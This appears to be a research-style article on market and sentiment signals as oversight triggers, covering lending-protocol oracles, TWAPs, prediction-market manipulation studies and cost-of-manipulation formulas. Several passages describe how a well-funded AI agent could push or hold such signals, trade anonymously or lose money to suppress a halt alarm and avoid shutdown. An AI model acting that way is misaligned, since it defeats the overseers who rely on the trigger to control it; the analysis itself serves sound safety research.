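# Market signals as oversight triggers, and how far well-funded AI agents could move them

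## How a price or a sentiment score comes to decide something

A market signal is a number that summarises many people's trades, such as a price, an average of prices, or the probability of an event implied by a betting market. A sentiment signal summarises what people post, say or rate, and they need not have money at stake. Officials and investors have long consulted both before making decisions. In some settings, a trigger now replaces their judgement. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts, stops or escalates a decision as soon as a signal crosses a set level.

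Such triggers already operate in finance. Lending programs on blockchains allow the forced sale of a borrower's collateral when its reported price falls far enough. Stock exchanges suspend trading when an index drops by a set percentage. A few online organisations adopt or reject proposals based on which of two market prices is higher. Economists have proposed that a bank's falling share price should oblige a supervisor to step in, or should convert a type of bank debt called contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) into shares.

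A price is an attractive trigger because it moves within seconds and reflects what people know, including people no committee would think to ask. But anyone with money can trade, including those who stand to gain or lose from the decision, and one of them could be an autonomous AI agent with a large budget.

### From a trade to a forced sale

The lending program Aave lends one cryptocurrency against a deposit of another and monitors each loan with a single ratio. Aave's *Health Factor* defines this ratio as the value of the collateral multiplied by a percentage (the liquidation threshold) and divided by the debt. A borrower who deposits $10,000 of ether at a threshold of 80% and borrows $6,000 has a ratio of 1.333. The position can be liquidated if the ratio falls below 1, which for this borrower happens when the collateral loses more than a quarter of its value and is worth less than $7,500.

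Anyone may then repay some of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. People compete to do this first, so they mostly use bots. While the ratio stays above 0.95, they can repay at most half of a debt this size, but at 0.95 or lower they can repay all of it. No step checks whether the price is right. The margin can also be smaller than in Aave's example. Morpho, another lending program, gives the example of a loan of 150,000 digital dollars against two bitcoin-backed tokens worth $100,000 each. With a threshold of 86%, that loan can be liquidated if the tokens' price falls by about 13%.

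A program on a blockchain cannot access outside facts by itself. An oracle is a service that delivers such a fact, most often a price, to a program that acts on it. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into a source where trades set the price, an oracle that turns those prices into a steady feed, and an application that acts on the feed. Most oracles in use collect prices from conventional exchanges and data providers, according to *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026), while a smaller class relies only on trading on the blockchain itself. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi*, a 2023 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that oracles that import outside data can put trusted parties back into a system designed to work without them.

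### How a pool sets a price, and how an average blunts it

Much on-chain trading takes place in automated market makers (AMMs), which are pools of two assets that anyone can trade with at a price set by a formula. In the constant-product design that Müller and colleagues analyse, the price is the ratio of the two reserves, and every trade must leave the product of the reserves unchanged.

Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000. The price is $100, and the product of the two amounts is 1,000,000. Someone sells another 100 tokens into the pool. With 200 tokens in the pool, the dollar reserve has to shrink to $5,000 to keep the product the same, so the seller receives $5,000 and the price drops to $25 (leaving fees aside). The same sale into a pool ten times as large would have moved the price only to about $83. The larger pool has greater depth, which is the amount of money it takes to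 move a price by a given amount.

The seller in the small pool received $5,000 for tokens worth $10,000 elsewhere. The cost of manipulation is the smallest loss of this kind that a trader must accept to move a signal by a given factor. The other $5,000 is now available to an arbitrageur, a trader who profits by pushing a mispriced asset back towards its value, who can buy cheap tokens from the pool until the price is near $100 again.

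If a lending program acted on the latest price, one large trade could sway its decisions. Many lending programs therefore use a time-weighted average price (TWAP), which averages the price over a window and weights each price by how long it lasted. Bai and colleagues estimate that such averages account for around 60% of on-chain token pricing. Uniswap's *Oracles* explains that the exchange keeps a running total of the price for every second since the pool opened. To calculate the average, a program subtracts the total at the start of the window from the total at the end, then divides by the length of the window.

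Suppose five price readings each stand for one minute: $100, $100, $25, $100 and $100. The third is false. The running total reaches $425, so the average is $85. The table applies this example to a borrower with 100 tokens as collateral, a debt of $6,000 and a threshold of 80%.

| What happened | Readings ($) | Average ($) | Ratio | Forced sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false low reading | 100, 100, 25, 100, 100 | 85 | 1.13 | No |
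| Two false low readings | 100, 100, 25, 25, 100 | 70 | 0.93 | Yes, wrongly |
| True price $70, one false high reading | 70, 70, 100, 70, 70 | 76 | 1.01 | No, wrongly |

If the trigger used the raw price, a single minute at the false $25 would have exposed the borrower to liquidation. With the average, the false price has to last for two minutes out of five. The time a false reading must last before the trigger acts on it is called the dwell time. Uniswap makes this wait risky for the manipulator by recording each price at the start of a block (a batch of transactions), before any new trade. A false price therefore has to last from one block to the next, which gives arbitrageurs a chance to trade against it.

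Averaging can also hide a real fall in price. If the $25 price had been accurate, the average would still have been $85, even though the collateral would already have been worth less than half the debt. Bai and colleagues note that a longer averaging window is harder to distort but lags further behind the market.

### Prices that stand for probabilities

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. At a price of 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event 50% likely expects to gain by buying, and one who thinks it 10% likely expects to gain by selling. Practitioners therefore read the price as a probability, as *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains.

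The reading is only approximate. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) note in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that traders who buy contracts as a kind of insurance can bias the price, and that a herd of amateurs can pull it away from the underlying value altogether. Someone also has to declare whether the event happened before anyone gets paid, so a prediction market depends on its referee much as a lending program depends on its oracle.

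In a decision market, prices determine which action the organisers take. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* explains that the organisers first choose a measure of success and open one market for each available action. In each market, people forecast that measure on the assumption that the organisers take that action. The organisers then take the action with the highest forecast and cancel all trades in the other markets. For example, a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive would compare the forecast share price with and without the dismissal. Government by such markets is called futarchy. Its inventor, the economist Robin Hanson, reports in *Futarchy Details* that MetaDAO, a blockchain-based organisation, had been using it for key decisions for about a year.

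### Two failures, and two ways to cause them

Somebody can cause a false alarm by making a trigger fire when it should not, or a suppressed alarm by keeping it from firing when it should. The second and third rows of the table show one of each.

Which failure matters more depends on what the trigger does. If it halts an AI agent, an agent that wants to continue has a motive to suppress the alarm. A competitor might prefer to set it off, and enough false alarms would give the operators a reason to disconnect the trigger. If the trigger grants approval, the agent gains by making it fire, while a competitor might prefer to suppress it.

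False alarms and suppression also differ in how long the manipulation has to last. A false alarm requires a false reading only for the dwell time, whereas suppression has to continue for as long as the danger does, against every trader who has noticed the danger. Lengthening the dwell time therefore makes false alarms harder to cause but real alarms easier to suppress. If a rule requires an hour of unbroken bad readings, one good reading an hour is enough to keep it from triggering.

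There are two ways to corrupt a reading. One is to trade in the market until the price is false, which costs more in a deeper market. The other is to corrupt the reporting, through a faulty or dishonest oracle or a false ruling on whether an event happened. The trigger then acts on a wrong number even if the market is deep and nobody has manipulated it. Someone rich enough could also leave the signal alone and change the underlying fact. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh think a few million dollars could plausibly distort the sales of a single product or the headcount of a small firm, but not national employment figures for a major occupation.

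### What anyone has proposed or built for AI

There appears to be no public example of a market price that can start or stop an AI system, and there are few proposals for one. The closest is in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), where people who benefit from a deployed agent pledge a special currency to an authorisation market, and people it harms pledge to a halt market. The agent holds none of the currency. If pledges to authorise exceed pledges to halt by a large enough margin, the system issues a signed licence that lets the hardware run the agent up to a set amount of computation, under a ceiling that pledges cannot raise. An agent that is already running needs a smaller margin to continue, which keeps the decision from switching back and forth when the margin is near the threshold.

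To keep wealth from deciding the outcome, the model adds up the square roots of the pledges on each side and squares the sum. Five supporters who pledge 4 each count for 100, and one objector who pledges 36 counts for 36, so the agent runs even though more money was pledged against it. This works only if the people are who they seem to be, because the objector's 36 would count for 324 if it were split evenly among nine people. Chandra and colleagues assume a reliable identity check and leave protection against collusion to others.

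Two features of the design limit what it can show about price triggers. First, the threshold applies to a tally of pledges; the model allows for a market forecast of how the agent will behave, but the gate does not use it. Second, the design excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which its authors call a market inappropriate. They name the agent's manipulation of the human electorate as their central open problem.

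Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, does address catastrophic risk, but gives markets a smaller role. AI evaluators with access to the code and training runs of every leading laboratory would forecast the probability of specified disasters, using prediction-market prices as one input. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause until the probability falls. Abaluck leaves the threshold for later work, but says that an extinction risk above 10% within a year would demand immediate action.

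Other writers borrow the circuit breaker from stock exchanges. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal, would slow or halt AI agents in a closed market when volatility or the rate of transactions between agents passes a limit. The response could range from higher transaction costs to a pause on all non-essential activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar breakers, along with compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. These breakers respond to what agents do in a market, not to traders' forecasts about them. Kill switches tied to market conditions are a familiar idea for AI agents that trade, but the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) found that the literature rarely specifies them in enough detail to reproduce.

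The systems people have actually built are smaller. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) implements market making among language models as a check on their answers, building on what it calls a toy implementation. Geodesic set up decision markets for a real purpose, choosing AI safety research projects, but the markets ranked proposals and did not supervise any AI system.

A regulator would also struggle to find a good market price for AI risk. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh are asking for sponsors because well-funded markets on the effects of AI do not yet exist. They warn that traders in a thin market cannot buy or sell without moving the price. *how ai will save prediction markets* puts science and technology at about 1.2% of trading volume on the big platforms.

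The evidence on how triggers hold up under attack comes from finance, mainly crypto lending, and applies to AI oversight only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on motive. Someone who attacks a lending program usually wants money, and so has no reason to spend more than the attack will bring in. An AI agent trying to avoid a shutdown might be willing to lose money on the attack.

There are three positions on whether a market signal can withstand such an adversary. The optimistic one is that markets correct manipulation, because anyone who trades against a false price can profit. A more guarded view is that a signal is only as safe as it is expensive to move, so someone with enough to gain will pay to falsify it. The third is that acting on a signal spoils it even without a manipulator, because traders who expect a decision to follow the price begin to price in the decision as well as the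 facts.

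## The case that traders correct a manipulator

On the optimistic view, traders correct a false price because they can profit by trading against it. The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea go further, arguing that potential manipulators make prices more accurate on average, because the money they lose pays other people to find out the truth.

The journalist Matt Yglesias objected to this view, arguing that polluters might gladly lose money in a market on climate change if a false price helped block clean-energy laws. An AI agent willing to lose money to avoid a shutdown raises the same worry. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson replied that such manipulators would be good for the market. If almost anyone can trade for real money, he expects the price to become more accurate as traders learn that a larger number of rich interests want to distort it.

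### How a manipulator's losses could buy accuracy

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents the formal argument, adapting a model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, informed traders know what an asset is worth, while other people trade for unrelated reasons. Dealers see only the sum of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that sum. Because dealers cannot tell which orders are informed, informed traders get a favourable price and profit at the expense of the uninformed.

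Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who also wants the price to be near a private target, and who dislikes any gap between the two in proportion to the square of its size. The other traders know about the manipulator but are unsure of the target.

They find that the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. If dealers expect the manipulator to buy 500 contracts, they ignore that much buying and treat only the difference as news. The price ends up too high if the manipulator buys 800 and too low if it buys 200, but these errors cancel out on average. Hanson accepts that a particular purchase can turn out to have moved the price. His claim is about the average over all the targets the manipulator might have had.

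They also find that more uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate. The reason is easiest to see in Kyle's basic model if we treat the manipulator as one more source of random orders. If *n* traders are informed, each expects to earn *s* × *u* ÷ (√*n* × (*n* + 1)), where *s* is the standard deviation of the error in the opening price and *u* is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. The final price leaves 1/(*n* + 1) of the original uncertainty, measured as variance.

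Suppose the opening price is typically wrong by 20 cents, uninformed orders typically come to 1,000 contracts in one direction or the other, and the research needed to become informed costs $60. A single informed trader would earn $100 before costs. Two would earn about $47 each, so only one person does the research, and half of the uncertainty remains. If a manipulator doubles the typical size of the uninformed orders, two informed traders would earn about $94 each and three about $58 each, so two people do the research, and only a third of the uncertainty remains.

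This result depends on informed traders having enough capital. In Kyle's model, when uninformed orders double in size, a lone informed trader doubles their own order too, so the price stays as accurate as before even if nobody else does any research. A trader on a fixed budget might be unable to do that. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), the first version of Hanson and Oprea's paper, assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected return and not how much they could lose.

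In the basic model, all the orders arrive together and the dealers then set one price, so the model cannot show how long a false price would last while people notice it, investigate and raise money. To correct a false price, traders must also be able to discover the truth at a reasonable cost. Outsiders can study an election, but they may have no way to learn whether an AI agent has concealed a failure.

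Even if all these conditions hold, a price that is accurate on average can be badly wrong at the moment a trigger acts on it. Hanson says his argument is no absolute guarantee, since the theory makes assumptions and the evidence does not cover every case.

### Markets where the price recovered

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested the idea in a 2006 laboratory market by giving some traders a reason to want a higher price. Those traders bid more, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade, and the manipulators did not make prices less accurate. *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, describes a second experiment, in which uninformed onlookers forecast an asset's value from market prices alone. Some traders had a stake in those forecasts and tried to influence them through the price, but the researchers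 found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate. The second experiment is the closer test for an oversight trigger, which would also rely on the price alone.

Camerer (1998) tested manipulation outside the laboratory, in betting on horse races, where the odds shift as people bet (*Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*). He placed bets of $500 and $1,000, cancelled them, and compared those horses with similar ones he had not bet on. The bets visibly moved the odds and had a slight tendency to attract other people's money, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. But cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds, so Camerer tested whether other bettors would follow a false signal, and nobody had to spend money to correct one.

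Political markets offer a harder test because the manipulator's money stays in the market. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) examined two sudden falls in the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, traded on the TradeSports exchange. On October 15, 2004, a single investor's large trades drove the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A 13-point fall on September 13 took about 45 minutes to reverse.

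The October seller put in about $20,000 and would have lost a little over a tenth of it by buying the contracts back immediately. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the episode could still count as a success, because newspapers covered it widely and a full-page advertisement in one of them would have cost $200,000. A trigger that acted on the latest price would have given the seller another way to succeed, since the false price would have needed to last only a moment.

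Rhode and Strumpf also collected newspaper reports of election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944. Bettors in the organised markets staked $158 million (in 2000 dollars) on the 1916 presidential race, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and each side accused the other of buying favourable odds. Prices returned to near their earlier level within days of these alleged attacks. But historical cases cannot show what the price would have been without the attack.

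For that reason, Rhode and Strumpf ran their own experiment during the 2000 presidential race. They made random investments in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, equal to about 2% of total trading. The exchange had two linked markets on the same race, so when they traded in only one, the other served as a comparison. Prices typically returned to their initial level within a few hours.

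### The Romney bettor of 2012

The most expensive suspected attempt to manipulate a prediction market lasted much longer. Rothschild and Sethi (2015, *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*) obtained a record of every trade in Intrade's presidential market, an exchange where wagers on the 2012 US election topped $230 million. A single account placed more than a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney to win and lost almost $6.9 million.

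This trader placed orders so large that other people's trades could not use them up. On election day the Intrade price barely moved for several hours, while the price on Betfair, a larger exchange, moved sharply. The trader removed the orders just as voting ended in Colorado, and the Intrade price immediately jumped to match Betfair's.

According to *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* (2012), a blog post written just after the vote, Barack Obama's chances on Intrade had been 5 to 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere for about three weeks, and 8 to 15 points lower in the last two days. For a long period Intrade had him at 67–72% while larger betting agencies had him at around 82%. A trigger set at 75% would have fired on the agencies' prices but not on Intrade's.

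Anyone could see the discrepancy, and traders could lock in a profit by betting on Obama at Intrade and on Romney elsewhere. The blog post's author and some colleagues did this and made about $500 each. But Americans could fund an Intrade account only by bank transfer, which took at least two days. People in other countries could pay by card, but could deposit no more than $2,000 in their first month. The opportunity might have gone by the time a wealthy trader had moved enough money to Intrade.

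The $6.9 million also overstates the average cost of holding a price like this, because the bettor would have received a large payout if Romney had won. A better measure is the price gap multiplied by the number of contracts. The blog post used this method to estimate that one person willing to lose $1 million could have caused the whole discrepancy.

Rothschild and Sethi call their evidence suggestive of manipulation. They think the trader may have wanted to boost Romney's fundraising, campaign morale and turnout, but they could not identify the trader. If it was manipulation, the manipulator lost heavily, as Hanson and Oprea would predict, but the price stayed wrong for weeks.

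### Pushes that lasted

Porter worked on both of the reassuring laboratory studies but also co-wrote one that found the opposite. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011; published in a journal in 2013) found that well-funded manipulators could ruin the information in prices and mislead people who used those prices to make forecasts. The manipulators' funding matters because, in Hanson and Oprea's model, informed traders can always afford to bet against them.

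In a laboratory experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers made too little use of the information in market prices when there were manipulators in the market. Suspicion of manipulation also led managers to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the price. An automatic trigger would avoid that mistake, but it would also act on false prices.

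Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the largest field experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They used Manifold, a site where users create markets on almost any question and trade in a currency called mana. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They traded to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lower it by 5 points in the second, and they did nothing in the third. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. If traders had fully corrected the pushes, the 10-point gap between the first two groups would have vanished.

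| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups (percentage points) | Share of the push that had faded |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Most of the first month's correction came in the first week. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, and without them only 41% of the initial price change had reversed. The interventions were very cheap, since Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana ($2) to move.

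The push faded more in some markets than in others. After a week, 47% of it had faded in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, compared with 23% in the rest. The figures were 33% in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in those with fewer. In markets where somebody had traded during the previous day, about half of the push had faded, compared with about a fifth in the others. Only this last difference was significant at the 5% level. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, nearly two-thirds of the push remained after a week.

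One limitation is that mana was play money. Users could buy it with dollars and donate its value to charity, but they could not convert it back to dollars. Manifold's forecasts were still informative. For example, events priced at 40% happened about 40% of the time. Rasooly and Rozzi also ran a follow-up in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The effect on prices shrank substantially over six days but was present on every day they measured it. The correction seemed faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

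Play money therefore does not seem to explain the result. The markets' small size is the more serious limitation. The main experiment's markets had an average of 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi intervened, and the dollar markets had 14. Someone designing a trigger could require a much busier market.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders dislike risk and have limited wealth, so a trader who thinks a price is too high will bet against it only up to a point. In their baseline simulation, with 11 traders who disagree about the odds, only about 40% of a 5-point push fades. The correction is larger when there are more traders. It shrinks if traders treat the price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it, and disappears if they adopt the price completely.

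Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes may have lasted because they were small enough to be plausible. A 5-point change looks like ordinary trading, whereas it was hard to believe that Bush's chances had fallen from 54% to 10% in three minutes without any news. This may help explain why their result differs from that of the political markets, where prices recovered within hours or days. It is also worrying for a trigger, because if the true price is a few points from the threshold, a manipulator needs only a small push, the kind that other traders are least likely to undo.

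They also doubt that busier markets would solve the problem entirely. A 4-point push in a very large market would cost more, but it would also cost more to undo, and traders might take such an expensive bet as a sign that the bettor knows something they don't. No one has run the experiment at that scale.

### Volume is a poor guide to who will push back

Trading volume can be a misleading measure of whether a market is large enough, because it includes wash trading, in which someone buys from themselves or an accomplice. These trades add no money that could oppose a manipulator. Researchers at Columbia University, including Rajiv Sethi, estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of the historical volume on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, was probably wash trading.

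Genuine volume can mislead too. The busiest account in Rothschild and Sethi's Intrade data traded almost 4 million contracts, more than 15% of the total, but never had more than $9,877 at risk. It made its money by selling all 22 contracts (21 on named candidates and one on any other winner) almost simultaneously, at prices that guaranteed a profit, so its profit didn't depend on whether any one price was right. Only 6% of accounts, with 15% of volume, belonged to traders who were willing to bet on either side, as economic theory expects informed speculators to be. A market's designer would learn more from depth, and from how much money traders bring in when a price is wrong.

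### A well-informed buyer can look like a manipulator

Before betting against a large buyer, traders also have to decide whether that buyer is wrong. In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that around $30 million of bets on Donald Trump had moved the price on Polymarket, and many observers suspected manipulation. The money came from a French trader, who later told the newspaper that he thought the polls understated Trump's support. He had commissioned his own surveys, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. Trump won, and the trader made tens of millions of dollars.

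Until the votes came in, his trades looked much like the Romney bettor's. Both bought heavily on one side and moved the price away from what other sources suggested. One-sided buying does not prove manipulation, since 87% of the traders Rothschild and Sethi studied never switched sides. One election result cannot show whether a trader was manipulating the price either, because an informed trader can be unlucky and a manipulator can happen to back the winner. Sethi (2012) thought observers were generally too quick to allege manipulation, but also that moving a price for a few hours took little money.

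Anyone who bet against the French trader because they assumed he was a manipulator lost money. Traders who remember this will be more cautious the next time a large buyer appears, which gives a real manipulator more time. The problem would be worse in a market about an AI agent's own conduct, where the agent may know more than anyone else. If it could trade anonymously, other traders would have good reason to follow large trades that might be its own.

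### Whether the correction comes in time

The two sides agree that a trade can move a price and that other traders tend to push it back. Whether the move sets off a trigger depends on how long the correction takes compared with the dwell time. The October 2004 attack on TradeSports faded within minutes, so a trigger that required an hour of unbroken bad readings would not have fired. That requirement would not have helped on Intrade or Manifold, where prices stayed wrong for weeks. If a contract settles after five minutes, traders have almost no time to correct its price. Faster, automated traders might help, but bots already did much of the trading on Manifold, and the manipulated prices still persisted.

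A fair test would use the market that will control the trigger. Experimenters could push its price at random times by varying amounts, including small ones, and record how long it stayed on the wrong side of the threshold. The slowest corrections would matter more than the average, because a manipulator can wait until few people are trading. If even the slowest corrections took less than the dwell time, that would be good evidence that a single push could not cause a false alarm.

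To suppress an alarm, a manipulator has to keep spending for as long as the danger lasts. Camerer withdrew his bets, and Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market, so neither experiment measured what it costs to hold a price against determined opposition. To measure this, experimenters would have to give someone a known budget to hold a false price on a question whose answer other traders could discover, then track whether the hourly cost rose as those traders brought in more money. Hanson and Oprea's argument implies that it should rise. If it stayed flat, a manipulator with a large enough budget could hold the price for as long as they liked.

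## The case that a signal is only as safe as it is expensive to move

Researchers who study oracle security estimate the smallest loss an attacker would have to take to move a signal far enough to matter, then compare it with what the attacker would gain from the false reading. They consider a signal safe when the loss is much larger than the gain. Safety therefore depends on how a price is used as well as on the market behind it, so a price that is safe to use for a $10,000 loan can be unsafe for a $10 million one.

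### The deterrence criterion

Müller and colleagues write the condition as Cost(*r*, *τ*) ≫ *B*(*r*, *τ*). The symbols have these meanings:

- *r* is the size of the error, as a factor. With *r* = 1.5, the reading is at least 1.5 times the true price, or at most the true price divided by 1.5.
- *τ* (tau) is the number of consecutive blocks for which the error lasts. To affect a trigger, it must at least equal the dwell time.
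- Cost(*r*, *τ*) is the smallest total loss that produces such an error, counting everything the manipulator buys or sells at the true price.
- *B*(*r*, *τ*) is the most that anyone could gain from the error.
- ≫ means "is much greater than". Müller and colleagues treat the gap as a safety margin and leave its size open.

In *Vault as a credit instrument*, Zbandut and Goldstein (2026) use a similar test to rate the risk of depositing money in crypto lending programs. They count manipulation as feasible whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppressed alarms harm depositors directly, because an inflated price hides bad debt as it builds up.

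### What it costs to move one pool

For a constant-product pool, the cost follows from the pricing rule. Suppose the pool holds *y* dollars and some tokens. To multiply the price by *r* without changing the product of the two reserves, a trader must multiply the dollar reserve by √*r* and divide the token reserve by √*r*. This gives two formulas:

- Capital needed: *y* × (√*r* − 1)
- Loss: *y* × (√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2)

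The loss is smaller than the capital because the trader gets tokens worth *y* × (1 − 1/√*r*) at the true price. The loss is the same if the price falls by the same factor. The second formula gives the $5,000 loss in the small pool described earlier, where *y* was $10,000 and the price fell by a factor of 4.

The table applies the formulas to an invented pool that holds $10 million in dollars and tokens of equal value.

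| Price multiplied by | Capital needed | Value of tokens received | Loss | Loss as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $488,100 | $465,400 | $22,700 | 5% |
| 1.5 | $2,247,400 | $1,835,000 | $412,400 | 18% |
| 2 | $4,142,100 | $2,928,900 | $1,213,200 | 29% |

An error of 10% costs $22,700 in this pool, but an error of 1% costs only about $250, because for small moves the loss grows with the square of the error. Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019) warned in *An analysis of Uniswap markets* that, because of this pattern, programs that use such a pool as an oracle should not be extremely sensitive to small price changes. But a trigger with a fixed threshold is extremely sensitive to them whenever the true price is near the threshold.

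Angeris and colleagues also showed that the cost grows in proportion to the pool's reserves, so every loss in the table would be ten times as large in a pool ten times as large.

### Why a large budget helps even when little of it is spent

Doubling the price in this pool takes a $4.1 million trade, so someone with $1.5 million could bear the loss but could not place the trade. Creating a 10% price error takes about 21 times as much capital as the trader loses. This capital requirement excludes many people who could afford the loss, but not a rich agent, which can sell the tokens elsewhere afterwards and recover most of its money.

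How far an agent can move a market price depends on how much money it has compared with everyone else in the market. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated betting markets that included a wealthy trader with a biased view. That trader could shift the price in proportion to their share of the market's capital. The shift was temporary, but it was larger and lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or copied one another.

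A manipulator without enough capital can borrow it. On a blockchain, a flash loan lets anyone borrow a large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) notes that such loans can make the part of the cost that grows with the size of the error negligible. They do not help if the false price has to last into the next block, because the borrower must repay before then. A dwell time of even one block therefore shuts out manipulators who have no money of their own, but not those who have the money to wait.

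### Where the formulas stop holding

The two formulas assume a single push on a token's price, in a constant-product pool without fees, when everyone can see the token's true price elsewhere. Real signals differ from each of these conditions, and some of the differences make manipulation much cheaper.

The loss in the table is money that the manipulator leaves in the pool, and arbitrageurs collect it when they push the price back. Hernando-Veciana calculates that if the manipulator can reverse the trade before anyone else acts, the round trip costs only the trading fees. With a fee of 0.3%, doubling the price of the $10 million pool and restoring it would cost about $17,600, compared with $1.2 million when arbitrageurs act first. Manipulation is therefore expensive because arbitrageurs respond to it, and a pool that nobody watches can be cheap to manipulate however much money it holds.

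If the error has to last, the manipulator's cost depends on how often arbitrageurs correct the price. Suppose a trigger needs ten consecutive false readings at *r* = 1.5. If arbitrageurs restore the price after each reading, the manipulator pays the $412,400 ten times, or about $4.1 million. If nobody restores it, one payment is enough. Müller and colleagues define the cost of a lasting error but leave a firm lower bound to later work, so the left-hand side of their criterion is still uncertain for any trigger with a dwell time.

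Trading fees make it slightly more expensive to push a price, but they also discourage correction, because arbitrageurs have to pay them too. Angeris and colleagues show that a pool's price can differ from the outside price by about the size of the fee before correcting it becomes profitable. With a 0.3% fee, a 0.2% error could go uncorrected, which would be enough to keep a trigger from firing if the true price had only just crossed the threshold. Blockchain users also pay for each transaction, and sometimes pay far more to control the order in which transactions take effect. Hernando-Veciana treats these as fixed costs because they rise with the number of prices someone distorts, not with the size of each distortion.

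Many pools no longer follow the simple constant-product design. In Uniswap's third version, people who supply money to a pool can concentrate it within a chosen range of prices. The price is then hard to move inside that range but may be easy to move outside it. The total in the pool is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reaching a particular threshold. Müller and colleagues suggest adding up the cost along the path from the true price to the false one, using the depth available at each point.

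The assumption of a known true price is the hardest to satisfy in oversight. Müller and colleagues value the manipulator's trades at an outside price that those trades cannot affect. Ether has such a price because it trades heavily on many exchanges. A prediction market on whether an AI agent has hidden a failure has no such price until the question settles. Until then, traders cannot tell whether manipulation or news moved the price, and if enough of them trade in the same direction as the manipulator, the manipulator may be able to sell to them without loss. The formulas would overstate the cost of manipulating such a market.

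### What a false reading is worth

In a lending program, *B* is the money someone can take by using a false price. For example, a trader spent $10 million inflating a token's price on Mango Markets, then borrowed and withdrew over $116 million against it. The program's designers can at least put a ceiling on *B*, because the program holds a known amount of money.

A manipulator can also move one market to profit in another. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. In the median window, people traded only about 105,000 of these contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Even so, net trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window jumped by about 50% after the contract launched.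 The jump was largest when the outcome was still close to even, and part of the resulting price change reversed within ten seconds.

Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In normal windows, a side with a 90–100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows, it lost 34% of the time when the late trading ran against it. They identified 821 suspected manipulators from their profits, so some may just have been lucky. Together, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and broke even in the other windows. The late price pushes largely stopped after Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price.

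Someone who looked only at Binance would have seen traders losing money for no apparent reason. Pushing the price could be profitable because the contract's whole payout depended on which side of a threshold the price finished. Moving the price slightly past the threshold was enough, and that cost little.

If an oversight trigger uses a signal to determine whether an AI agent may keep running, *B* is whatever that decision is worth to the agent, and this value need not appear in any market. An agent trying to finish a task might accept a trading loss that looks irrational to others. This inference extends the criterion that Müller and colleagues developed for programs that hold money, and nobody has tested it on a working oversight trigger. Zbandut and Goldstein concede that their comparison of cost and benefit misses attackers with non-economic goals. They treat such attacks as rare events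 to examine separately, but for an oversight trigger these attacks would be the main case.

The size of *B* would also be uncertain, which makes matters worse. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives the example of a health agency that consults a prediction market on the coming flu season to decide how many vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker may know something useful about the season, but it also profits if the forecast is high. In the paper's model, the company trades first and one other trader follows.

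If both traders know that the company has this motive, the price can still reflect the company's information. A company with real evidence of a bad season can prove it by making a trade so costly that a company without such evidence would not copy it. This works only under certain conditions, and even then the model has other outcomes in which information is lost. But if the second trader is unsure whether the company has an outside motive, and any such motive would be large, no trade can establish trust. An AI agent that could trade through anonymous accounts would put other traders in the second trader's position.

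### Whether losses would still stop the manipulator

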